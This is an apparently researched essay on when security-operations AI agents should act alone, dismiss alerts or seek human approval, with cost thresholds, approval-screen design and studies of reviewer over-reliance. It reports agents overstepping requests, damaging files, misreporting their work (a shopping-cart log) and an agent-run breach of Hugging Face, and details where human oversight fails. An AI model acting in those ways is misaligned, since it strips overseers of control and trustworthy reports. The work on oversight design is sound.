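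Some people also doubt that human approval can keep up with the number of agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports from the Black Hat conference that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, and that a human in the loop isn't always the recommended safeguard. The article is about agents in general, including those a SOC has to monitor.

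CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and ReliaQuest all sell products that promise faster response, and they choose which cases to count and which numbers to headline. Not all of their findings support autonomy. Palo Alto Networks found that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage materially helped the attacker in over 90% of the incidents it studied. It lists faster response third among its priorities, after reducing exposure and limiting how far an intruder can get.

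Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made a similar argument after an AI agent driven by OpenAI models broke into its systems in July 2026. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) concludes that defenders need AI to keep pace with attacks that run at machine speed. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that AI helped the company detect and reconstruct the intrusion.

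The details support autonomous containment less clearly. According to an extract from Hugging Face's timeline, which skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the attacking agent spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems. The company recovered about 17,600 of its actions, spread over four and a half days, which is two or three a minute. In an intrusion that long, a ten-minute wait for approval would have done little harm, provided that somebody had noticed the agent early. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the malware with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. A SOC that lets a defensive agent act alone at night should check beforehand that the underlying model won't refuse.

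### Why average speed doesn't justify every action

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that the defenses that stop even the fastest attacks are not new and don't require AI. He points out that attacks have been automatic for decades. In 2003, a program called SQL Slammer infected almost every vulnerable computer on the internet in under ten minutes. His argument is a good one for prevention, but it does little to justify approval gates, because nobody could have approved containment in time if SQL Slammer got in.

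Sophos (2026) also plays down the role of AI. Its lead author, John Shier, says AI "is adding scale and noise but not yet replacing attackers." Sophos could confirm only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its year of cases. Kutscher also doesn't regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. These judgments predate the attack on Hugging Face, which an AI agent ran from start to finish. Sophos also has a commercial interest, since it sells round-the-clock monitoring by human experts as well as AI.

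Waiting for approval is only part of the delay in responding to an attack. ReliaQuest's two figures, 16 hours and four minutes, each cover a complete process, and the slower one presumably includes time the alert spends in a queue and time someone spends investigating it. An agent could investigate in two minutes and then ask an on-call analyst for approval, which might take another five. The total of seven minutes is well within CrowdStrike's average breakout time but far too slow for its fastest case.

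Sometimes the delay is in detecting the attack. In the Sophos cases, attackers stole data about two hours before anyone detected them, so even an agent that acted immediately on detection would typically have been too late to stop the theft.

The most important objection is that breakout times describe real attacks, while most of the alerts an agent has to decide about are harmless. If a login has a 2% chance of being hostile, the fact that attackers reach a second machine in 29 minutes is a reason to investigate quickly, but a weak reason to cut off a server that the whole company uses.

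### A rule for acting, ignoring and asking

Decision theory can combine these considerations. Let p be the probability that the alert comes from a real attack. Ignoring a real attack does harm L, and containing something harmless causes disruption D. Assume for now that containing a real attack stops it completely and does no harm itself.

The agent can also escalate, meaning that it asks a person and waits. Each review costs R, mainly in analyst time, and a real attack does harm W during the wait. With a perfect reviewer, who approves every correct containment and refuses every wrong one, the costs are:

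| Choice | Cost if it is an attack | Cost if it is harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | L | 0 | pL |
| Act | 0 | D | (1 − p)D |
| Escalate | W + R | R | pW + R |

Without a reviewer, acting is better than ignoring when

(1 − p)D < pL

D < p(D + L)

p > D ÷ (D + L).

If ignoring an attack is as bad as containing a false alarm, the agent should act when an attack is more likely than not. If ignoring an attack is nine times as bad, the agent should act when the probability of an attack is above 10%.

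With a reviewer available, acting alone is better than escalating when

(1 − p)D < pW + R

D − R < p(D + W)

p > (D − R) ÷ (D + W).

The total harm L has dropped out, so a possible loss of millions doesn't by itself justify skipping approval, though advocates of autonomy often stress how much a breach can cost. The decision depends on how much harm happens while the request is pending, and therefore on the speed of the attack. If the attacker needs three days to do the damage and the reviewer answers in ten minutes, nearly all of the loss is still avoidable after the wait.

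Closing an alert is also a decision that an agent can take alone. It is better than escalating when pL < pW + R, or

p < R ÷ (L − W).

### A laptop and a server

Take two cases with invented costs. If the agent wrongly isolates the accountant's laptop, the company loses $2,000 in work and help-desk time. Ignoring a real intruder there costs $50,000, of which $5,000 would occur during a wait for approval. Each review costs $100. For a production server that handles customers' orders, a wrong isolation costs $500,000, as does an ignored attack, and waiting costs $50,000. The thresholds for acting alone are:

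Laptop: (2,000 − 100) ÷ (2,000 + 5,000) ≈ 0.27

Server: (500,000 − 100) ÷ (500,000 + 50,000) ≈ 0.91

So if the agent thinks an attack is at least 27% likely, it should isolate the laptop without asking, even though it would often be wrong. It should ask before isolating the server unless it is at least 91% sure. Some products may use a single confidence threshold for all containment actions, which would be much too strict for laptops or much too loose for servers.

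In OpenSec, the benchmark that gave models containment tools, about 70% of the models' actions hit the right target. With these costs, that would be accurate enough for an agent to act alone on laptops, but far from accurate enough for servers. But every OpenSec episode contained a real intrusion. If only ten of 1,000 alerts were real, less than 4% of the SIR-Bench agent's containments would be correct, so it should ask a person before containing even a laptop.

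The thresholds for closing an alert without review are much lower, at about one in 450 for the laptop and one in 4,500 for the server. The agent in the earlier example closes 2,850 alerts, including three real attacks, so about one closure in 950 is wrong. If all the alerts concern laptops, reviewing every closure would cost $285,000 and prevent $135,000 of harm, so the SOC shouldn't do it. If they concern servers, the same reviews would prevent $1.35 million of harm, far more than they cost.

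The time a reviewer takes to answer can matter as much as the type of machine:

| When the reviewer answers | Laptop: harm during the wait | Laptop: act alone above | Server: harm during the wait | Server: act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost at once | $500 | 0.76 | $5,000 | 0.99 |
| As in the main example | $5,000 | 0.27 | $50,000 | 0.91 |
| Not until morning | $25,000 | 0.07 | $250,000 | 0.67 |

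A SOC with nobody awake at 3 a.m. therefore has good reason to give its agent more freedom at night. Disruption may also cost less then. If few people place orders before morning, and wrongly isolating the server costs only $100,000, the overnight threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.29. The SOC could instead pay someone to answer approval requests quickly, which would make approval worthwhile for far more decisions.

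### When the reviewer misses most mistakes

All of this assumed a perfect reviewer. Suppose instead that the server's reviewer approves every correct proposal but stops only 30% of the wrong ones, the catch rate in the earlier example of the analyst with 200 requests. The other 70% of false containments go ahead, so escalation costs

pW + R + (1 − p) × 0.70 × D.

At a probability of 0.3, that is

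15,000 + 100 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 500,000 ≈ 260,000.

| Choice for the server, at p = 0.3 | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Escalate to a perfect reviewer | $15,100 |
| Ignore | $150,000 |
| Escalate to a reviewer who stops 30% of mistakes | $260,100 |
| Act without asking | $350,000 |

Asking this reviewer is better than letting the agent act alone, but worse than ignoring the alert. Escalation would be better than ignoring the alert only if the reviewer stopped more than about 61% of wrong proposals. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw a wrong "malicious" verdict rejected it 46% of the time. Judging an email is a different task from deciding whether to isolate a server, but that result gives little reason to assume the reviewer would stop more than 61%.

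A weaker reviewer is worth consulting over a narrower range of attack probabilities. For the server, a perfect reviewer is worth consulting at almost any probability up to 0.91. With a 30% catch rate, the range shrinks to about 0.44 to 0.75, and below a catch rate of about 10% it disappears. The agent should then act alone if an attack is more likely than not, and otherwise do nothing.

Few SOC managers would accept an agent that ignores a 40% chance of an attack on a production server, and they would be right. The result comes from limiting the agent to full isolation or nothing. Suppose it could block only the suspicious connections, with a disruption cost of $20,000 if it is wrong, and that this stops 80% of the harm from a real attack. At a probability of 0.3, the expected cost is

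0.7 × 20,000 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 500,000 = $44,000,

less than a third of the cost of ignoring the alert. A milder action that staff can easily undo may do more for safety than a second signature on a drastic one.

### What breaks the rule

The rule requires a probability, and an agent's stated confidence may be a poor estimate of it. Some of the models tested so far state confidence that is barely related to whether they are right. Suppose an agent says it is 95% sure about the server but is right in only 70% of such cases. It will act alone, at an expected cost of $150,000, when asking a perfect reviewer would have cost about $35,000. The SOC can correct for this by checking how often the agent was right in past cases where it claimed 95%, if enough outcomes have been recorded. An attacker who wants the server offline could also imitate an intrusion until the agent's confidence passes the threshold.

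The costs are also uncertain. The $2,000 estimate for the laptop may be about right if it belongs to an accountant, but it could be far too low if it belongs to a surgeon in the middle of an operation. The harm from an attack is even harder to estimate, because most intrusions cost little and a few, like the one at Target, cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A SOC can often use rough figures if it checks how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. At a probability of 0.6, isolating the laptop without asking is the best choice if a mistake costs less than about $7,750. That is probably safe to assume if the owner is an accountant, but not if nobody knows who owns the laptop, in which case the agent should find out before acting.

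The calculation also treats each mistake separately. If a false warning like Microsoft's in the Entra case led an agent to isolate 500 laptops in the same hour, users would queue for the help desk and the average cost per laptop would be far above $2,000. The same false warning would also make the probability estimate wrong for every laptop. An agent that calculates the expected cost one laptop at a time can't detect either problem, so the rule also needs a cap on the total number of actions.

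Finally, a review costs more than $100 if it keeps the analyst from other work. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each request can handle 48 in a shift, so if the agent sends 200, it matters which 48 get reviewed. At a probability of 0.2, review by a perfect reviewer saves about $500 for the laptop compared with isolating it immediately, and about $90,000 for the server compared with ignoring the alert. The analyst should therefore see the server first. Once the true cost of a review passes about $1,700, no laptop case is worth escalating, and the agent should decide all of them alone.

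### When to stop looking for evidence

An agent can also look for more evidence before it acts or asks. Suppose there are 100 alerts about laptops, and 20 are real attacks. At the costs above, isolating every laptop would cost $160,000, and sending every case to a perfect reviewer would cost $110,000. Instead, the agent first spends a few minutes looking for a specific trace, present in 18 of the 20 attacks and eight of the 80 harmless cases. The delay costs $500 per real attack. The agent then isolates the 26 laptops with the trace and escalates the other 74.

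| Source of cost | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay during the check | 20 × $500 | $10,000 |
| Wrong isolations | 8 × $2,000 | $16,000 |
| Harm while two attacks wait for review | 2 × $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Reviews | 74 × $100 | $7,400 |
| Total | | $43,400 |

The check cuts the cost by more than half compared with escalating everything. A second check might also help, but at some point the harm from further delay outweighs the benefit of more evidence.

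Mathematicians call the choice of when to act an optimal stopping problem. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler apply the idea to network defense. At each moment the defender either continues to watch or "stops", which here means taking a defensive action. The defender has a limited number of these actions. It never knows for certain whether an intruder is present, so it estimates the probability, called a belief, and updates it as evidence arrives. The best policy depends on the belief and on how many actions are left, since a defender with one action left may want to save it for a clearer case.

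Hammar and Stadler proved that the best strategies have a threshold form, in which the defender acts once its belief that an intrusion is under way is high enough. The software therefore only has to learn a few thresholds instead of a response to every possible history of alerts. Calculating the thresholds exactly is impractical for most real networks, so Hammar and Stadler estimate them with an algorithm called T-SPSA, described in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2025). It tries strategies in a simulator and gradually adjusts the thresholds towards those that perform better. They then tested the results on a digital twin, a working copy of a network, and T-SPSA outperformed the best existing algorithms in their setting.

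This supports using thresholds, and it models an unfolding attack better than a single calculation does. But the defender can only continue or act, so the model doesn't cover when to ask an analyst. The thresholds also depend on the simulated attacks and on the value the designers placed on each outcome. A company whose real attackers behave differently might need other thresholds, and it wouldn't find this out from a digital twin of its network.

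### Systems that learn when to ask

Other researchers have studied how to decide whether the model or a person should handle a case. The oldest approach, rejection learning, passes a case to a person when the model's uncertainty exceeds a fixed level. *FiFAR* (2023), which presents a dataset for testing such systems on fraud, notes an objection by Madras and colleagues that this approach ignores how well the person performs. Passing on an uncertain case doesn't help if the person does even worse than the model on that kind of case.

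Learning to defer takes the person's record into account. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) gives the quantity that such a system tries to minimize:

cost = machine's cost, if the model decides; human's cost, if the model defers

The system learns both to classify cases and to predict whether it or an analyst will do better on each. For example, it might learn that analysts reliably recognize the network tunnels their own students set up, and send those alerts to the analysts while handling routine phishing itself. This is close to the rule for escalation, except that the system learns how good the review is from past cases instead of assuming it.

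If one analyst were better at everything, the system would defer every case to that person and overload them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) proposes a method that assigns cases by the cost of different errors while respecting how many each reviewer can handle. The method fits a SOC well, although it was developed for human-AI decisions in general. In security, Ndichu and colleagues list cost-sensitive learning among the methods for filtering alerts before analysts see them. They also cite work by Shah and colleagues on the trade-off between speed, quality and cost in alert analysis. Both concern which alerts people should examine, and that is easier to decide than which machines to isolate.

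The training data for learning to defer is hard to get. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), which draws on fraud detection, points out that the method requires a human judgment on every training case, including the easy ones that people wouldn't normally see. For the SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, one day of training data would take 500 hours of work. Updating the system later is also hard, because analysts will have judged only the alerts it deferred, and those aren't typical. The paper adds that passing low-confidence cases to people brings large gains on its own, so a SOC may do better to start with that.

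An analyst's reliability also changes during a shift. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, criticize most earlier work for assuming that human reliability is fixed, when it varies with fatigue and other factors. Their system uses a reviewer's recent results to predict how reliable the reviewer will be on the next case. It could send a tired analyst fewer difficult requests near the end of the night, but it would need to know whether the analyst's recent decisions were right, which a SOC often doesn't find out for weeks, if ever. Planted test proposals could supply that information within minutes.

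The closest application to SOC work is Learning to Defer with Human Feedback (L2DHF), which ranks alerts by priority and learns from analysts' feedback which ones to pass to them. Ndichu and colleagues say it is more accurate than the systems its developers compared it with and defers fewer alerts, but they don't name those systems, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Because L2DHF only ranks alerts, a mistake may delay an analyst in reading one, whereas an agent that misjudges when to isolate a server can stop the company's orders.

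## How should a proposed action be presented to the analyst who must approve it?

An approval gate gives the analyst a screen to read and a few minutes to decide. Suppose the agent investigating the accountant's login now wants to isolate FIN-02, the server that runs the company's payments. A poor approval screen might look like this:

> **Critical threat on FIN-02.** The agent has determined with 96% confidence that an attacker is stealing data from this server. Recommended action: isolate host. Request expires in 15:00. **[Approve] [Deny]**

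The analyst can trust this message or not, but has nothing to check. A better screen for the same request would show the following:

| Part of the screen | What the analyst reads | Main reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and current state | Isolate FIN-02. It is still connected, and nobody has acted on it yet. | SOC field study |
| Evidence and its source | At 2:51, FIN-02 sent 4 GB to an address it had never contacted (firewall record shown). At 2:44, the accountant's account logged in to it (server record shown). | SOC interviews and field study, plus laboratory experiments |
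| Not checked | The agent can't open the calendar of planned changes. The EDR on FIN-02 has sent no data since Tuesday. | Laboratory studies of web agents |
| Systems affected | Payroll runs at 6:00 and will fail. Two other systems depend on FIN-02. | Experiment with office tasks |
| Best innocent explanation | Finance has started using a new off-site backup company. | Laboratory experiment, and the number of benign triggers in SOCs |
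| How to undo it | The analyst on duty can release the server in five minutes. Restarting payments takes 20 more. | Cases of difficult recovery |
| If nobody answers by 3:25 | The firewall blocks the unfamiliar address, FIN-02 stays connected, and the duty manager gets a call. | Cost calculation |

No experiment has tested all these parts together, and only some of the support comes from SOCs.

### What analysts ask for

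Alahmadi and colleagues concluded from interviews with SOC staff that a useful alarm should be reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. "Analytical" means that analysts can question the evidence and reason about it, and "transferable" means that the tool adapts to each organization's network. One incident responder said they could not respect an alarm "if you don't tell me the reason you fire". Context can settle a case quickly. Analysts at one SOC spent time on a large flow of data from a customer to another company until they learned that the customer had just bought that company.

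*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* describes six months that two researchers spent building language-model tools with the staff of a multinational company's SOC. The analysts judged a tool's output by whether they could inspect it quickly, whether similar cases gave similar results, and whether it saved more work than it created. They wanted the tools in one place, and suggested showing how the team had handled the same alert before and how likely an alert was to be false.

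Neither study tested whether meeting these preferences helps analysts catch mistakes. Alahmadi's interviews were mostly about conventional tools, since only two of the 20 people in the accompanying survey used AI for monitoring.

### An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested AI explanations on about 100 online workers per condition, who used an AI's help to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or to answer questions from a law-school entrance exam. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation did not improve accuracy, which was 88%, because it made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

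Explanations can increase over-reliance unless they make the answer easier to check, according to work by Vasconcelos and colleagues cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). A link to the evidence may not make checking easy enough. In Microsoft's phishing trial, every analyst could open a folder with the email's source code, its links and pictures of the linked pages, yet 46% of those who saw a wrong "safe" verdict accepted it. The explanations for these verdicts sounded right because Bono had taken them from harmless emails of a similar kind.

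Showing analysts the evidence may work better. After Banstola and colleagues added screenshots of the original sources to their assistant's drafts, analysts kept at least some of them in 95 of 105 closing reports. The language model handled only text, so it could invent a lookup result but couldn't fabricate the screenshots. This evidence comes from a real SOC, but it shows what analysts were willing to sign, not whether they caught more errors.

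The same study supports showing the current state of the server. In two tickets, analysts deleted the assistant's recommended action because the account was already disabled or the traffic already blocked.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation for security alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style. They were right 65% of the time with only a confidence bar, 71% with a short written reason, 78% when the screen showed what would have changed the AI's answer, and 82% with a confidence bar and a reason they could open. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor. The study had no group without explanations and gives no separate results for wrong advice, so it can't show whether explanations reduce over-reliance. Some novices accepted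 the written reasons uncritically.

### Show the effect, not only the command

If an approval prompt shows only the command "Isolate host", the analyst has to work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

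Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of showing more information on the approval screen. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from an office agent, and half of the requests broke a rule the user had set. In one scenario, the user had said that an auditor could receive only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file built from raw invoices, although the recipient and file name looked fine.

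| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact file, recipient and other details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing that information around the consequence was associated with eight percentage points fewer bad approvals after adjustment, but this difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 20 points fewer to four points more. The volunteers also saw far more bad requests than a SOC analyst would, which may have kept them alert.

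A SOC has a similar problem when an agent asks to isolate the second of two login servers, because the request looks just like the one for the first. The screen can show the difference only if the software has that information. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89% of the violations, so reviewers would have had no warning of about one in nine. For FIN-02, the list of affected systems depends on how well the company has recorded what uses the server.

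### What the agent left out

People seldom review all of an agent's work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews with 17 software developers, who oversaw their agents mostly through spot checks. It also cites a study of four engineers whose attention declined as a task went on.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed the log, although the cart held only two. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, people found errors faster but were not meaningfully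 more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that reviewers also need to know what the agent looked for and didn't find, and which sources it never opened. An agent that misses a check may also fail to list it, so a SOC shouldn't rely on the agent to write the "not checked" row. Ordinary software could compare the agent's lookups with a list of checks that the SOC requires before anyone isolates a server. Reports from one tool in the multinational's SOC gave some of this information in a section on gaps in the data, and the tool's developers told the model to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing.

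The evidence for showing an innocent explanation is weaker. In one version of the review experiment, the AI highlighted the best evidence for both answers whenever its confidence was low. People agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve. A SOC has a further reason to show an innocent explanation, because so many of its alerts are benign triggers. The agent that proposed the isolation may argue badly for the innocent explanation, so a separate agent could write this row, like the challenger in Tsegai and colleagues' system.

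### Should the analyst decide first?

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they accept an answer. Researchers call designs that do this cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion, using a task unrelated to security. The analysis covered 199 online workers who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

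| On questions the AI got wrong | Suggestion shown immediately | With a forcing function | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Over all questions, the two groups with AI help were about equally accurate, at 56% and 57%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex and liked them slightly less, though the difference in liking could be chance.

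*From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a review of similar studies, also finds that people rely less on wrong AI advice when they make their own decision before seeing it. It reports that deciding first takes more time and reduces trust, and that experts who do so are less likely to use an AI's advice even when the AI is more accurate than they are.

Tests with language models have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. People who first had to identify the plan's assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who considered how changing the plan would affect the result. But they did not do significantly better than people who got no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions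 group's odds of judging the work correctly were less than half those of the group without questions. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend questions about assumptions despite these conflicting results.

In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people wrote answers to personnel questions with a language model. Forcing functions improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from false AI text. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. Similarly, an analyst might decide that FIN-02 should stay connected, then see the agent's advice to isolate it and do so "as a precaution".

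None of these experiments used SOC work, but Microsoft's trial suggests that a SOC could try the idea without losing much productivity. Bono estimates that 83% of the productivity gain came from letting analysts skip the emails the agent judged harmless, and only 17% from showing them verdicts and explanations. A SOC could hide the agent's verdict on the remaining cases until the analyst has decided, and still keep most of the gain. But analysts who know that an agent has filtered their queue can guess its verdict on those cases. For FIN-02, the analyst would have to see the evidence and choose an action before seeing the proposed isolation. That is probably worth an extra minute for a payments server, but not for each of 200 requests.

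### Confidence and wording

The "96%" on the poor screen is useful only if the agent is right in about 96% of such cases. The model's confidence figures in the review experiment were inaccurate, so the researchers corrected them before showing them. In the meal experiment, telling people when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. Rajhans found that people did worst with the confidence bar alone, and 42% said they rarely looked at the details behind it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies test how such signals affect SOC analysts' decisions.

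A track record would be more informative. For example, the screen could show that 14 of the agent's last 20 proposals to isolate a server were correct. This may still not be enough, because the analysts in Microsoft's trial knew that 5% of "safe" verdicts were wrong and still missed many of those errors.

The word "determined" is also a problem because it presents a guess as a finding. In the email task that Tariq and colleagues set, confident wording made people more likely to follow the model. This effect could last if Malamas and Koutras are right about early impressions. It is safer to state as fact only what a record shows, such as the 4 GB transfer, and to label the rest as the agent's interpretation.

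### When time runs out

A request with a time limit should state what happens if the analyst doesn't respond. An analyst who sees only "Request expires in 15:00" can't tell whether the request will lapse (an approval gate) or the agent will isolate the server (a veto window). A widely used scale of automation, reprinted in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, places approval gates and veto windows on separate levels.

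The earlier cost figures suggest what the default should be. Once the time has run out, no reviewer is available, and the agent can only prevent the harm that hasn't happened yet. For the laptop, $45,000 of the $50,000 is still at stake, and a wrong isolation costs $2,000. Isolating it is better than doing nothing if the probability of an attack is above

2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 45,000) ≈ 4%.

For the order server, $450,000 is still at stake and a wrong isolation costs $500,000, so the threshold is

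500,000 ÷ (500,000 + 450,000) ≈ 53%.

If the analyst doesn't answer a request, a proposed action on a laptop should therefore usually go ahead, while silence about an important server should lead to a milder action and a call to somebody else. This conclusion comes from arithmetic with invented costs, not from an experiment. Whatever the default, the log should record an unanswered request as unreviewed, or an auditor will count it as approved.

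### Forty requests at once

If a false warning leads an agent to propose 40 account suspensions, the screen could group them and show that all 40 depend on the same warning from Microsoft. But one click could then lock out 40 people, so the analyst needs to be able to open any case and remove it from the group.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action separately. Another group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four types of action, such as spending money.

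In Yan's test, standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. Participants in that group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved many of the agent's requests. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, a person had approved 133. Yan didn't test grouped requests or security staff, but a SOC that groups requests should still measure what share of unwanted actions its analysts block before and after the change, rather than assume they will use the time saved to look more closely.

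### Two approvers, one summary

Requiring a second approver for actions on a server like FIN-02 could stop more of the agent's wrong proposals. If each of two analysts stops 30% of them and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so together they stop 51%.

Two analysts who read the same summary tend to make related mistakes. Suppose the summary omits the one fact that would reveal the error in seven of ten wrong proposals, and each analyst catches the other three. Together they catch 30% of the wrong proposals, the same as either would alone. The second approval adds a delay and another name on the record but catches no more errors. It may also make the first analyst less careful, and the second may hesitate to contradict a colleague who has already approved.

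Real pairs probably fall between these cases. Two approvers also refuse more correct proposals than one would. If each independently refuses 2% of them, the pair refuses about 4%.

Tsegai and colleagues saw a similar problem with AI reviewers, which could introduce new errors when they worked from the same context as the original investigation. The analogy is limited because people bring their own experience to a summary, but it suggests giving the second approver different information and hiding the first approver's decision. For FIN-02, the best second approver may be someone from the finance department who knows whether the department has a new backup company. At three in the morning, that means waking someone up, so the SOC would have to reserve this step for the few servers whose isolation could stop payroll.

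## What can people control before and after an agent acts?

A SOC might wake somebody in finance to approve isolating the payments server, but it can't do that for every laptop. For most of an agent's actions, people instead have to exercise control by deciding beforehand what it may do, limiting how much it does at once, and checking its work afterwards. Governments recommend nearly all of these measures, but there is little evidence from real SOCs about how well any of them works.

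### Writing a standing authorization

An instruction such as "contain high-confidence threats" leaves almost every decision to the agent. Whoever writes a standing authorization has to decide which actions the agent may take, on which machines or accounts, on what evidence and for how long, and who is responsible for the result. The table below is an example with invented numbers for a company with 5,000 machines.

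| | Laptops | Administrator accounts | Production servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may act alone to | Isolate the laptop, but leave the help-desk chat connected | End open sessions and require a new login with a security key | Block one suspicious connection |
| Evidence required | A record from that laptop's EDR and one from another tool | An odd login and a harmful change, with no matching planned work | A firewall record and a matching record from the server |
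| The action lasts | Four hours, unless an analyst extends it | Until the administrator logs in again | 30 minutes, unless the service's manager extends it |
| Limit per hour | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| A person must approve | Wiping the laptop | Disabling the account | Isolating the server |
| The agent may close alerts alone | Yes, with audits | No | No |
| Who answers for the result | SOC manager | Head of IT | Manager of the service on that server |
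| The permission ends | After 90 days, or when the model changes | After 90 days, or when the model changes | After 90 days, or when the model changes |

The agent has the most freedom with laptops because mistakes there do the least harm. It can end administrators' sessions but not disable their accounts, so the staff who would have to repair a mistake can still log in. In the FIN-02 case, the agent could block the unfamiliar address immediately but would have to ask before cutting off the server, which would stop payroll.

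Ordinary software should enforce these conditions, because agents often act without checking evidence about the target, as the models in OpenSec did. A simple program can block the action if either of the two required records is missing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance that CISA and other agencies released in May, recommends that system designers or operators decide when an action needs approval. It also recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges.

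A product's settings may also not do what their names suggest. Defender lets customers choose an automation level for each group of devices. According to Microsoft, Defender can still disrupt attacks without manual approval at the level called "Semi". The SOC should therefore test each rule by having the agent attempt something the rule forbids.

### Three ways to decide how much autonomy to give

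A recent proposal for security teams, the autonomy matrix, records decisions like these in a table with one row for each kind of work. It sets separate levels of autonomy for reading data, changing things, sending messages, spending money and deleting. For example, an agent might read logs freely while a person approves every deletion. Each row has an expiry date. After that date, the agent needs approval for anything it used to do alone until the accountable person renews the row. The proposal includes invented examples but no results.

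Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, define five levels, from fully manual to fully autonomous, and give a formula for choosing between them:

autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

Complexity, risk and trust each run from 0 to 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Trust depends on how well the AI explains itself, how it has performed and how uncertain it is. If both weights are 0.5 and the task is as complex and risky as possible, autonomy equals trust. An agent with a trust score of 0.95 then gets an autonomy score of 0.95, which counts as "fully autonomous". Taken literally, the formula would let a trusted agent isolate any server on its own. Good explanations also raise the trust score, although explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. Mohsin and colleagues' examples are more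 cautious than their formula, and keep people in charge of responding to unfamiliar attacks.

They also define human control as 1 minus autonomy. By that definition, if two agents both act without approval, a manager who has carefully limited what one agent may do has no more control than a manager who has set no limits on the other.

Mohsin and colleagues tested their approach in war games at a simulated port, where four attackers faced ten defenders who had an AI assistant. The defenders gave the assistant more freedom as they came to trust it. Response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%. Analysts had to reverse some unintended blocks, but the paper doesn't include the number, so it's hard to tell whether the defenders' trust was justified.

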